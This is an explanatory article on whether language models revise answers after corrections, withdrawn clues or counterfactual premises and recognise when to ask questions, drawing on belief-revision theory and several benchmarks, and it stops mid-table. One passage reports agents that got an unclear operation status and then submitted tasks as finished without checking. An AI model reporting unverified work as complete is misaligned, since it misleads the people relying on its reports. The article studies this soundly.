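# Whether language models revise beliefs after counterfactual changes and recognise when a query is needed

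## What it means to revise a belief or to need a query

To revise a belief is to change an answer, or the set of possibilities that remain open, because the evidence has changed. A query is a request for information, which may go to a user, a test environment or a search tool. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to revise their beliefs when, for example, a colleague corrects a figure halfway through a task, and need to make a query when a customer leaves out the detail that decides the case. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that most reasoning benchmarks (shared sets of test problems) measure neither ability, because they give the model a complete problem and score only its final answer.

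### Belief as a pattern of answers and actions

In the behavioural sense, a model's belief is what it answers, or acts as if it accepts, given its context (the text it has before it). This definition implies nothing about inner experience. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a version of it from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text that agrees with P, when someone asks it directly. The paper also warns that question answering gives a narrow view of belief, since a model might tell a user that an event is likely and then refuse a good bet on it.

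Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how consistent models' answers are with their actions. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including probability estimates and decisions such as whether to order a test or take a bet at stated odds. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of these outputs and used it to predict the rest. They required a higher degree of belief to make the matching action more likely, so that the number could not encode arbitrary behaviour. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared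 with 50 per cent by chance. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions shifted when the same gamble was presented as a bet instead of as penalties for errors.

The word "belief" is therefore justified for capable models, at least in one-off decisions, which are the only kind Smolin and Wilder studied. They also distinguish a model, which is a fixed set of trained weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text. They had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from the reasoning the instance had already written. A correction in a conversation doesn't alter the weights, so it changes the instance's belief rather than the model's.

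Earlier work changed the model itself. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) updated single beliefs in trained models, then checked whether the beliefs that follow from the altered one also changed and whether unrelated beliefs stayed the same. Both checks matter just as much in a conversation.

Some philosophers would still not say that language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts that a model may represent the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but argues that representing something is not enough for believing it, because a belief is supposed to be true and is defective when false. Experiments on revision don't need to settle this question if they draw conclusions only about models' answers and actions.

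### The classical theory

Logicians and computer scientists studied belief change long before language models existed. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, starts from a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. To add this fact and keep the database consistent, we must give up at least one of the four entries, and logic alone does not determine which.

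Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave the subject its standard form, which carries their initials as the AGM model. It represents a believer by a set of sentences that includes everything the sentences imply. Contraction removes a sentence and asserts nothing in its place; other sentences may have to go too, or the removed one would follow from them again. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it. A formula called the Levi identity links the two operations. To revise a belief set K by p, first contract K by the negation of p, then add p:

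K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In both operations, a believer should give up as little as possible. For example, someone who learns that one swan is black has no reason to doubt that Sweden is in Europe.

Unlike the AGM model, Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, a 1979 design for computer programs, records the reasons for every conclusion. When a reason is withdrawn, the program can drop the conclusions that rested on it alone and keep those with other support.

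The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives an example of why the reasons for a belief matter. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first and from his belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to, although before the news they would have given the same answer to any question about the party or Ms Smith.

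### A hidden number and four clues

Fan and colleagues built several hundred games in which a model must find something hidden by asking questions, and they illustrate the format with a number between 1 and 4. A slightly larger version is enough to show most of what the later experiments test. The number lies between 1 and 8, and the player has four clues:

- above 4: yes
- even: yes
- above 6: no
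- above 2: yes

The first clue leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8. The second leaves 6 and 8, and the third leaves 6. The fourth adds nothing, because every number above 4 is also above 2.

Research on language models applies the word "counterfactual" to several ways of disturbing such a problem, and they call for different responses.

| Change | Numbers that still fit | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
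| Correction: "above 4" was really "no" | 4 | 4 |
| Withdrawal: disregard the clue "above 4" | 4 and 6 | Ask, or leave the answer open |
| Premise contrary to fact: in this game 5 counts as even and 6 as odd | 5 | 5 |

Fan and colleagues use the term "counterfactual revision" for a test in which a clue is corrected. In AGM terms, the player revises by replacing "above 4" with its negation. The hidden number is the same as before; only the report about it was wrong. If someone had secretly swapped the number for another, the old clue about evenness would be useless too. The theory of belief change treats that case separately, as updating.

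Withdrawing a statement is contraction. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) stress in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* that it removes the statement without asserting its opposite. A player who hears "disregard the first clue" and answers 4 has mistakenly treated the clue as false.

A counterfactual premise leaves every clue in place but conflicts with what the model learned in training. The model must reason from the premise anyway, which is hard because it tends to fall back on ordinary arithmetic, under which the answer is still 6.

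The game also separates three judgements about information. Suppose the first clue is gone, so that 4 and 6 both fit. The problem is now underspecified, meaning that the given information does not determine the answer. A player must notice that something is missing and work out which fact it is. Asking "Is it above 4?" or "Is it 4?" would settle the answer. But a player could notice the gap and still waste a turn asking "Is it above 1?", which is true of both numbers.

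The remaining judgement, necessity, identifies which of the clues already given the answer depends on and which could be removed. With the four original clues, the first three form a minimal sufficient set, meaning that together they settle the answer but no smaller part of the set does. Without "above 4: yes", both 4 and 6 fit; without "even: yes", 5 and 6 fit; and without "above 6: no", 6 and 8 fit. Logicians call such a set a kernel.

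If the first clue is corrected to "no" again, the answer becomes 4, which changes whether two of the other clues are needed, even though the clues themselves stay the same. "Above 6: no" is no longer needed, because no number up to 4 is above 6. "Above 2: yes", which was unnecessary before, is now needed to rule out 2. A player who had discarded this fourth clue as useless could not tell whether the answer was 2 or 4.

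Both tasks use the same information: which clue excludes which number. In the original game, only the first clue excludes 4, only the second excludes 5 and only the third excludes 8. The fourth excludes 1 and 2, which the first also excludes. Anyone who knows this can see at once that correcting the first clue makes 4 possible again, that the number must be even regardless of that clue, and that the fourth clue is needed to exclude 2 once the first no longer does. A solver does not have to store all this, as Doyle's system would. It can start again from the corrected list, and it can test a clue by leaving it out and solving again. But it must then ignore the old clue and keep applying the other three, even though all of them are still in the conversation.

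Clues that can each be removed individually can't always be removed together. If we add a fifth clue, "equal to 6: yes", any single clue can be removed, because either the fifth alone or the first three together are enough. A model that checks the clues one at a time and then discards every one it could do without will have none left, so a list of unnecessary clues is correct only if all of them can be removed at once.

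### Four outcomes of a change in evidence

A change in the evidence may or may not change the right answer. Park and colleagues distinguish answer-changing cases from answer-preserving ones, and a model can make mistakes in both.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer should stay the same** | Correct retention | Over-revision |
| **Answer should change** | Inertia | Revision, correct only if the new answer is right |

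Keeping 6 after the correction of the first clue is inertia. Abandoning 6 because someone withdrew the needless fourth clue is over-revision. The same correction can also be answer-changing for one question and answer-preserving for another: "What is the number?" goes from 6 to 4, and "Is the number even?" stays at yes. (A contextual perturbation, such as a rewording of the clues, also preserves the answer, but there the evidence itself stays the same.)

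In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) measures the two errors as rates. The inertia rate is the share of answer-changing cases in which the model repeats its first answer. The over-revision rate, which Dhanda calls over-flip, is the share of answer-preserving cases in which the model drops its first answer. Both rates count only cases in which the first answer was right, because a model that was wrong at first had no justified belief to keep or give up.

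The inertia and over-revision rates mean little on their own, because a model can avoid all inertia by always changing its answer and all over-revision by never changing it. A test also needs to measure accuracy after the change, since a player can move from 6 to 2 and still be wrong. Dhanda adds the share of "uncertain" replies, because a model that answers "uncertain" both before and after the change looks perfectly stable.

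### Monitoring and control

Several of these tests carry the label "metacognition", a term from psychology for monitoring one's own knowledge or reasoning and acting on the result. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognition into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta-level, and in control it flows back to start, continue or stop an activity.

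*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) gives the example of a student preparing for an exam. The student reads and memorises at the object level, while also tracking how well they are learning the material and adjusting how they study. Either the tracking or the adjusting can fail. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students were to study each item until they felt sure of recalling everything, but they later recalled 49 per cent.

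In the number game, monitoring would mean noticing that 4 and 6 both fit, and control would mean asking a question instead of guessing. After a correction, monitoring would mean noticing that 6 depended on the bad clue, and control would mean reconsidering the numbers that clue had excluded. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between an AI system noticing an error and adjusting its strategy to correct it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) adopts Nelson and Narens's principle that monitoring becomes useful only when coupled to control.

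Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested whether language models withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones. Twenty models answered questions in five areas and chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The score is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. Accuracy was a poor predictor of this score. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth on the score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second on the score. DeepSeek R1 answered almost everything correctly but withdrew more than nine in ten of its answers. The rankings of the most accurate models are imprecise because these models make few errors to withdraw. GLM-5 missed about six of 98 questions in one area and only one of 88 in another.

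A sixth task let the models ask for a hint before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best withdrawal score, answered directly 98.6 per cent of the time, and Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without regulation. The scoring suggests a milder interpretation. A correct answer after a hint earned half credit, so a hint was worthwhile only if it at least doubled the model's chance of being right. Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1 on the task, and on most questions a hint would have lowered its score.

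A correct answer does not demonstrate monitoring or control. Someone who guesses between 4 and 6 is right half the time, and a correct guess hides the fact that they should have asked a question. A correct 4 after the correction may come from understanding what depended on the first clue, solving the whole puzzle again, or guessing between 2 and 4. As Park and colleagues write, "Neither rejecting nor repeating the prior answer alone demonstrates correct reassessment." Abe and Bob's answers differed only after the news about the party changed the evidence, which revealed that they held their beliefs for different reasons.

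## Games in which a clue is corrected or must be judged needless

Fan and colleagues used the same set of games to test how well a model solves a puzzle, handles a correction and identifies which clues were needed, so we can compare the three abilities. Their benchmark contains 474 of the question-and-answer games introduced above. Each game is a small computer program that holds a hidden state, such as a secret number.

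### How a game runs

The program first picks a hidden state from a fixed range of possibilities. Every game has five such ranges, graded from easy to hard, so a full pass through the benchmark takes 2,370 runs. The model starts with only the rules, which list the questions it may ask and the tags it must put around them. On each turn it sends either one question or its final answer. The program works out the true reply to a question and adds it to the conversation. Another part of the program checks the final answer. A model that runs out of turns before submitting an answer loses.

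Because a program produces every reply, the researchers can alter one reply and leave the rest of the game unchanged, as the correction test requires. The program can also list every permitted question with its answer, which the necessity test depends on.

The hidden material is a set, a sequence, a tree or a graph. A set has no order, so games with sets depend on membership, overlap and size. In a sequence, position and order also matter. A tree arranges its elements as parents and children. A graph is a network in which a player may need to work out paths, cycles or which points can reach each other.

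Fan and colleagues also sort the games by the kind of inference they require. In a deductive game, the model has complete rules and derives what must follow. In an inductive game, it sees examples and infers the rule behind them. In an abductive game, it sees an outcome and reasons back to the most plausible cause. Under the definition of deduction, the premises fully determine the hidden state, which would leave the model nothing to ask, so presumably the program's replies count among the premises.

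A more serious problem is that induction and abduction, as defined, allow several rules or causes to fit the same observations. A model could therefore give an answer that fits everything it has seen and still lose, unless the checking code accepts every such answer.

### Results without a correction

The table gives the percentage of games that six models solved with truthful replies. The last column is the mean over all five levels.

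| Model | Easiest level | Hardest level | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 81.31 | 67.93 | 74.21 |
| Claude-4.5 | 81.86 | 67.09 | 73.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74.68 | 59.28 | 65.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.61 | 40.53 | 49.17 |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 59.92 | 36.53 | 45.49 |
| Qwen3-max | 58.65 | 32.28 | 43.67 |

Gemini-3.1-pro and Claude-4.5 solved almost the same share of games, but Gemini took 6.77 turns on average and Claude took 12.93. Fan and colleagues give them efficiency scores of 10.96 and 5.69, which match the success rate divided by the average number of turns. This formula rewards haste as well as skill, because a player can save a turn by guessing while two answers are still possible as well as by asking good questions. GPT-5.4 took 7.92 turns on average, and its score works out at about 6.2, which is higher than Claude's even though Claude solved about 1.5 times as many games.

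More questions are no cure either. Deepseek-3.2 used substantially more turns than the other models and solved fewer than half of its games.

Models usually did best at deduction, but in games about sets, Qwen3-max, Deepseek-3.2 and GPT-5.4 did better at induction. Fan and colleagues, who report these figures, nonetheless call deduction the strongest kind of inference for all models. Abduction was often much harder. GPT-5.4 solved 80.90 per cent of the deductive sequence games but only 32.46 per cent of the abductive ones, while Gemini-3.1-pro solved 86.76 and 63.08 per cent respectively. This weakness may matter for revision, since a player given a correction must also reason backwards, from the changed report to the hidden states that could now explain it.

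Later models probably play such games better. *Witness* (2026) used interactive puzzles in which the player must normally discover the rules. When given the rules, Claude Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 of its runs and scored 97.8, which was 34.1 points more than it scored with a prompt of the same length that gave general advice but no rules. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, still had substantial difficulty when given the rules. Fan and colleagues always supply the rules, so some current models would probably exceed their baseline of 74 per cent, although their games differ from those in *Witness*.

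### Games lost to formatting

A model can lose a game without making a reasoning error if it writes a question or an answer in a form the program can't read. Fan and colleagues attribute 316 of Gemini-3.1-pro's failures to this, 195 of Deepseek-3.2's, 171 of Qwen3-max's and 122 of GPT-5.4's. Few games ran out of turns: 20 for Deepseek-3.2, 15 for Qwen3-max and one or two for the others.

If these counts come from the 2,370 baseline runs, Gemini-3.1-pro, the best player, failed about 611 games, more than half of them because of format errors. For GPT-5.4, format errors account for about a tenth of failures. On the same assumption, Gemini solved about 86 per cent of its games without a format error and GPT-5.4 about 52 per cent, so the gap in reasoning may be wider than the headline figures show.

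Whether such failures belong in a measure of reasoning depends on how the software handles them. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download) as agents that book trains, match invoices and repair code. One small model, Nemotron-3-nano, completed no tasks. In 64 of its 72 runs, the last message was an attempt to use a tool, written in a format the software did not recognise. A different parser might have given the same model a different score.

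Results also depend on whether a game continues after a malformed message. In *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B made at least one format error in each of 1,351 runs and later returned to a valid format in all of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) counts format failures separately from errors in carrying out a long task, and reports a format failure rate of around a tenth overall. Fan and colleagues would need to separate the two in each of their conditions, because a longer or more confusing conversation gives a model more chances to make format errors.

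### A false reply, corrected one turn later

In the counterfactual-revision test, the program gives a false answer to the model's second question and corrects it on the next turn. The hidden state never changes, so after the correction the model has all the information that a player given truthful replies would have. Its context also contains the false answer, which it must disregard, and perhaps some of its own reasoning based on that answer.

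| Model | Success without correction (%) | Success with correction (%) | Fall in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.21 | 57.56 | 16.65 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.17 | 36.69 | 12.48 | 25% |
| Qwen3-max | 43.67 | 35.99 | 7.68 | 18% |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 45.49 | 40.21 | 5.28 | 12% |

All four models did worse, and their average drop was larger than when Fan and colleagues reworded the rules or inserted irrelevant text. Gemini-3.1-pro lost the most points, partly because it started from a higher baseline. GPT-5.4 lost slightly more in proportion to its baseline.

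Chance is unlikely to explain falls of this size. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) ran two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, twice on 215 puzzles with identical prompts, and overall accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points. However, between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong, and between 9 and 13 from wrong to right. If a model wins a single game without a correction and loses it with one, that is therefore weak evidence that the correction caused the loss.

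Fan and colleagues conclude that current models often fail to update their reasoning after evidence changes. But a model can also lose by answering before the false reply is corrected. In the four-number version of the number game, two truthful replies ("odd" and "above 2") are enough to determine the answer, so a perfect reasoner given a false second reply may submit a wrong number at once. If such games are counted, they look like failures of revision. The risk is greatest for players that need few questions, which may be one reason why Gemini-3.1-pro fell so far.

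A player who asks a third question chooses it based on the false reply, so that question may be wasted too. Each extra turn also adds a risk of a format error. If the errors counted for Gemini-3.1-pro come from the baseline and every turn carries the same risk, the rate is about 2 per cent a turn, and two more turns would lower its success rate by about 3 points. That would explain only a small part of its fall. The player may also treat the program as unreliable after a false reply and repeat its first question to check. This is reasonable with an unreliable source and doesn't show that the player has failed to take in the correction.

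### What a control would add

Isolating revision requires comparing a correction that changes the right answer with an interruption that does not, such as the correction of a clue that another clue makes redundant. Fan and colleagues did not make this comparison. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, made a similar one for ordinary tasks. They took 414 problems in arithmetic, programming, database queries and the use of software tools, and had a simulated user reveal each one over several messages. In one problem, the user is buying four bags. Partway through, the user may clarify that number, propose two bags and then reject the idea, or propose two bags and accept it. Only accepting the change to two bags alters the right answer.

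They also put whole problems into a single message, which removes the back-and-forth but keeps the proposal and the decision. The table shows eight models' mean accuracy in per cent.

| What the user does | Over several messages | In one message |
|---|---|---|
| States the original task | 55.43 | 91.73 |
| Adds two clarifications | 51.00 | not tested |
| Proposes a change, then rejects it | 47.37 | 84.21 |
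| Proposes a change, then accepts it | 49.88 | 85.11 |
| States the changed task outright | not tested | 90.85 |

In the longer conversations, an accepted change lowered scores by 5.55 points. Harmless clarifications, used as a control, lowered them by 4.43 points, which leaves 1.12 points attributable to the change itself. A rejected change lowered scores more than an accepted one, even though the model should carry on as before after a rejection.

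The results from single messages are stronger evidence that outdated content is itself a problem. Models were 5.74 points less accurate when the message contained both the old number and an accepted replacement than when it contained only the new number. The tasks were equally hard in their plain forms, so the loss comes from having to work out which number applies. The same difficulty can produce inertia when the user accepts the proposed replacement, or over-revision when the user rejects it. Chen and colleagues found that the additional errors often contained rejected or superseded content, as if the model treated everything the user had mentioned as if it still applied.

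These figures can't simply be subtracted from those of Fan and colleagues. A user who switches from four bags to two changes the task, whereas a program that corrects a reply is correcting an earlier misreport of a fixed fact. But in both cases the model has to replace one item and keep the rest, and Chen and colleagues show how much of an apparent failure to revise can come from the interruption.

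The newer models they tested also differed from one another. Over all 414 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 61 per cent without an interruption and 62 per cent after an accepted change, so the change did not lower its score. Clarifications lowered it to 54 per cent, entirely because of the programming tasks, where it fell from 88 to 58 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 63 per cent without an interruption, 61 with clarifications, 60 after an accepted change and 54 after a rejected one. Its main weakness was therefore over-revision, which Fan and colleagues' test cannot detect.

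### Which error the model makes

Fan and colleagues record only whether the model wins, so three different failures all count as losses. The model may keep reasoning from the false reply (inertia), discard the truthful first reply along with the false second one (over-revision), or discard only the false reply and then make an unrelated mistake.

*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) measures some of these outcomes separately. Models answered questions about videos as clues arrived one by one, and the researchers examined the turns on which a new clue ruled out the model's previous answer. Fourteen open-weight models repeated the refuted answer on 29.0 to 65.0 per cent of these turns. Four frontier models, the most capable commercial ones in the study, did so on 14.7 to 29.4 per cent. GPT-5.4 moved to an answer that fitted the clues on 53.8 per cent of these turns, so on at least a sixth of them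 it neither repeated its old answer nor found one that fitted.

Here the model has no false clue to discard, and only its own answer is wrong. The result still gives reason to doubt that inertia explains most of GPT-5.4's losses in the number games and related games, because a model can abandon an answer and then fail to work out what remains possible.

Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains long logic problems in Chinese, some with questions that change one of the given facts. Another model classified the errors of seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Only 1.1 to 4.3 per cent of each system's errors came from carrying an original fact into the changed situation or confusing the two situations, while 23 to 50 per cent came from overlooking valid possibilities. The first figure would be low anyway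 if few questions changed a fact, so it does not measure how often models fail to update when a fact changes. The models also read the problem and the change together, without first committing to an answer.

Agents that have to act on a correction show a drop in performance similar to the one in the games. Zhu and colleagues ran each of 15 models on two versions of 24 tasks, with the same final requirements in both. One version gave the right information from the start. The other began with an outdated item, such as an old rule or figure, and explicitly corrected it when the agent first used it.

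The models completed 129 of 360 runs when they had the right information from the start, and 97 when it came as a correction. With the correction, they failed 52 runs that they had otherwise completed and completed 20 that they had otherwise failed. Most of those 20 gains are probably chance, because each model tried each version of a task only once and a correction gives it no information that the other version lacks. Chance should cause some losses too, so the corrections probably caused fewer than 52.

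The losses were also uneven across tasks. Two finance tasks and one information lookup task produced 19 of them and no gains, while the three software tasks produced seven gains and one loss. A general inability to revise would more likely lower results on all tasks. Zhu and colleagues did record whether corrections were delivered, and 31 of the 360 never reached the agent, mostly in runs by two of the weakest models. Like Fan and colleagues, they had no harmless correction for comparison.

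### Clues the model could do without

For the necessity test, the program lists every question the rules allow, with its true answer. The model tries to solve the game from this list. It also names the answers it considers unnecessary. The researchers then delete those answers and have the model solve the game from the rest.

| Model | Success when asking its own questions (%) | Success with all replies (%) | Success after deletion (%) | Share of replies deleted |
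|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.21 | 70.76 | 48.87 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.17 | 54.80 | 37.89 | 0.76 |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 45.49 | 42.48 | 18.21 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.67 | 46.25 | 32.97 | 0.62 |

Giving the models all the replies helped surprisingly little. GPT-5.4 gained 5.63 points and Qwen3-max 2.58, while the other two models did slightly worse than when they asked their own questions. Poor questioning therefore can't explain most of the failures in the baseline. Even with every fact the game could provide, the models failed to combine them, or perhaps overlooked the useful ones in a long list.

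Gemini-3.1-pro's score fell by 3.45 points in the version without questions, though it should have risen if the model made most of its format errors while asking questions. Either Gemini made many of those errors in its final answer, or the long list caused about as many new failures as it prevented.

Deletion reduced every model's success more than the correction did. Success fell by 13 points for Qwen3-max, 17 for GPT-5.4, 22 for Gemini-3.1-pro and 24 for Deepseek-3.2. Fan and colleagues infer that models are better at using evidence than at identifying which evidence is necessary.

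The high share of deleted replies means little unless we know how many replies a game needs, because the complete list is very repetitive. Suppose the rules of the four-number game allow eight questions, which ask whether the number is odd, whether it is above 1, 2 or 3, and whether it equals each of the four candidates. If the number is 3, the single reply "equal to 3: yes" identifies it, so a player can safely delete the other seven, or 0.88 of the list. A player who instead keeps "odd: yes" and "above 2: yes" can delete 0.75. Both choices are minimal sufficient sets, although the second is twice as large as the first.

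Gemini-3.1-pro's 0.83 might therefore be close to ideal, though Fan and colleagues do not report the size of the smallest set of replies that would have been enough. It deleted the largest share of replies, yet it kept 69 per cent of its success rate, the same as GPT-5.4 and almost as much as Qwen3-max, which deleted far less. Deepseek-3.2 deleted about as much as Qwen3-max but kept only 43 per cent. Which replies a model deletes evidently matters more than how many.

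For any selection of replies, the program could check whether the evidence is sufficient by going through the possible hidden states and counting how many still fit. Zhang and colleagues use a similar procedure to check their logic problems. They remove one rule, have a solver find the situations that the remaining rules newly allow, and compare these with the text. In the games, the count would distinguish a model that deleted a vital reply from one that kept enough evidence but failed to solve the puzzle.

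The success rates also include games that the model could not solve even with all the replies. Gemini-3.1-pro failed 29 per cent of games with the complete list, and its score after deletion still counts those games. If it solved only games after deletion that it had also solved from the complete list, it failed 31 per cent of the games it had previously solved. If its later successes instead included every game it had failed before, that figure would be 72 per cent. The true figure is probably nearer 31 per cent, and could be measured by testing only games that the model had already solved.

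Some variation would remain even then, and a second attempt with nothing deleted would measure it. *Puzzling-Bench* used this approach when it removed the hints that people had posted with 40 of its puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 10.5 points on those puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 15.0. The researchers could compare these losses with the small changes on the 215 puzzles that never had hints.

Successes after deletion need checking too, because a lucky guess can hide the deletion of a vital reply.

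A model that names too many replies as needless may still have understood the puzzle. It may have correctly judged whether each reply could be deleted on its own, while the researchers delete all the named replies at once. A fair test has to make clear that the remaining replies must be enough to solve the puzzle.

### Necessity judgements by later models

Zhang and colleagues ask the question explicitly and use a solver to determine the answer. Some of their 100 hardest problems require a minimal sufficient set of evidence. Others require a minimal explanation core, which is a group of rules that contradict one another but would no longer do so if any one were removed. The seven models could write and run code, and in half of the attempts they also had a library for modelling logic problems.

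The models correctly answered 31.1 per cent of the questions involving minimal sufficient sets without the library and 35.1 per cent with it. They averaged about 36 and 38 per cent over all 100 problems, so these questions were only slightly harder than the rest. Questions about explanation cores were far harder, with 15.3 per cent answered correctly in both conditions. Because the problems combine several difficulties, a low score may not come only from difficulty judging which clues are necessary. Even so, models several months newer than those Fan and colleagues tested still find it hard to identify a smallest set of clues in a large problem, even with a computer to help.

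A model could answer such a question correctly without metacognition, the label Fan and colleagues give both of their tests. Zhang and colleagues examined the code and found that most models usually wrote ordinary Python programs, which commonly listed the candidate solutions and filtered them by the rules. A program can find a minimal set in the same way, with no record of which clues the model relied on when it first reached its answer.

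### Knowing what was needed and knowing what to ask

The necessity test is applied after all the answers are known, whereas a player must choose a question before knowing the reply, so the two tasks can favour different questions. Suppose the hidden number lies between 1 and 8 and turns out to be 6. The reply "yes" to "Is it 6?" is enough by itself, and a model that keeps only this reply has judged perfectly. But "Is it 6?" is a poor opening question, because seven times out of eight the reply is no and seven numbers remain. It leaves 6.25 candidates on average, while "Is it above 4?" always leaves four.

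A model could therefore be good at identifying the decisive clue but bad at looking for it, or the reverse. Gemini-3.1-pro asked efficient questions and won most of its games, but when the replies it judged needless were deleted, it failed to solve at least three in ten of the games it had solved from the full list. The test also leaves out the decision whether to ask at all, because the program has already asked all the questions for the model.

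Zhu and colleagues come closer to that decision in another part of their study. In twelve tasks, the agent's first attempt at an operation, such as a booking, returned an unclear status. The operation had taken effect in half of the runs, and the agent could find out whether it had by checking the current state. The unclear reply occurred in 310 runs. The agents checked first in 63 of these and retried the operation first in 12. In the other 235 they did neither successfully, and in 214 of those they submitted the task as finished. The operation had not taken effect in 116 of the 235 runs, and none of the 116 reached its goal.

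## Changing one premise of a logic problem

Short logic problems avoid many of the games' complications. The model reads a few premises and asks no questions, so it can't waste a turn or answer before a correction arrives. Researchers can change one premise and compare the model's new answer with what the premises now support.

### A third premise that casts doubt

Belief-R, an early test of this kind, comes from Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*. They adapted it from the suppression task, an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. A typical problem starts with two premises: a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she does have one. It follows that she will study late. Then a third premise arrives, in one of two versions:

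- If the library stays open, she will study late there.
- If she has textbooks to read, she will study late there.

Most people weaken their conclusion to "she may or may not study late" after the first version, because a closed library would keep her out. After the second, most keep their original conclusion, since the textbooks are another reason to go.

Wilie and colleagues had language models write problems like this from a database of everyday causes and effects. Five people answered each one, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. In 1,074 of the resulting problems the third premise should change the answer, and in 670 it should not. The tested models answered once after two premises and again after all three. Accuracy on each group gives a separate score for updating and for maintaining a belief, and the overall score is their average:

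overall score = (updating accuracy + maintaining accuracy) / 2

Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, the strongest being systems such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Many smaller models could reason from the first two premises but almost never updated their conclusion after the third. Larger models updated more often, but those that were good at updating tended to be bad at maintaining. The best overall scores were around 50 per cent. A model that always kept its first conclusion would also score 50, with 0 for updating and 100 for maintaining, and so would a model that always answered "may or may not". We would therefore expect this trade-off if the models differed mainly in how readily they answered "may or may not", and hardly at all in how well they told the two kinds of premise apart. Asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

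Belief-R's answer key also counts a logically correct answer as a failure to update. The question asks what necessarily follows if the premises are true, and in classical logic an extra premise never cancels a conclusion. The library premise makes an open library sufficient for studying late but not necessary, so a model that still concludes that she will study late is strictly correct. The expected answer depends on assuming, as most people do, that someone who mentions opening hours has a reason for doing so. Belief-R therefore measures both revision and agreement with human readers about unstated conditions.

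Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona (2025), in *ReviseQA*, extended the idea to longer conversations. Each turn adds or removes facts or rules, and the model has to reassess its conclusion. They found that models often became logically inconsistent as the changes accumulated.

### Four kinds of edit

For DeltaLogic, Dhanda took problems from FOLIO and ProofWriter, two collections of logic problems written in ordinary English, and made one small edit to the premises of each. The model labels a statement as true, false or uncertain, then reads the edited premises and labels the same statement again. There are four types of edit, illustrated below with invented examples in which the statement to judge is "Dana has a key".

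| Edit | Premises before | Change | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add support | Night staff normally have a key. | Add: Dana works nights. | Uncertain, then true |
| Add a defeating fact | Night staff normally have a key. Dana works nights. | Add: Dana handed in her key today. | True, then false |
| Remove support | Night staff normally have a key. Dana works nights. | Remove: Dana works nights. | True, then uncertain |
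| Add an irrelevant fact | Night staff normally have a key. Dana works nights. | Add: Dana plays the cello. | True both times |

To write the error rates as formulas, let y₀ and y₁ be the correct answers before and after the edit, and let ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ be the model's answers. C is the set of episodes in which the correct answer changes, and U is the set in which it stays the same. Pr(A | B) is the share of B cases in which A happens.

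Inertia = Pr(ŷ₁ = ŷ₀ | episode in C, ŷ₀ = y₀)

Over-revision = Pr(ŷ₁ ≠ ŷ₀ | episode in U, ŷ₀ = y₀)

Abstention = Pr(ŷ₁ = uncertain)

Dhanda ran four small models, with between 0.6 and roughly 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy before the edit | 0.300 | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.950 |
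| Accuracy after the edit | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.450 | 0.850 |
| Inertia | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Over-revision | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| Abstention | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.350 |

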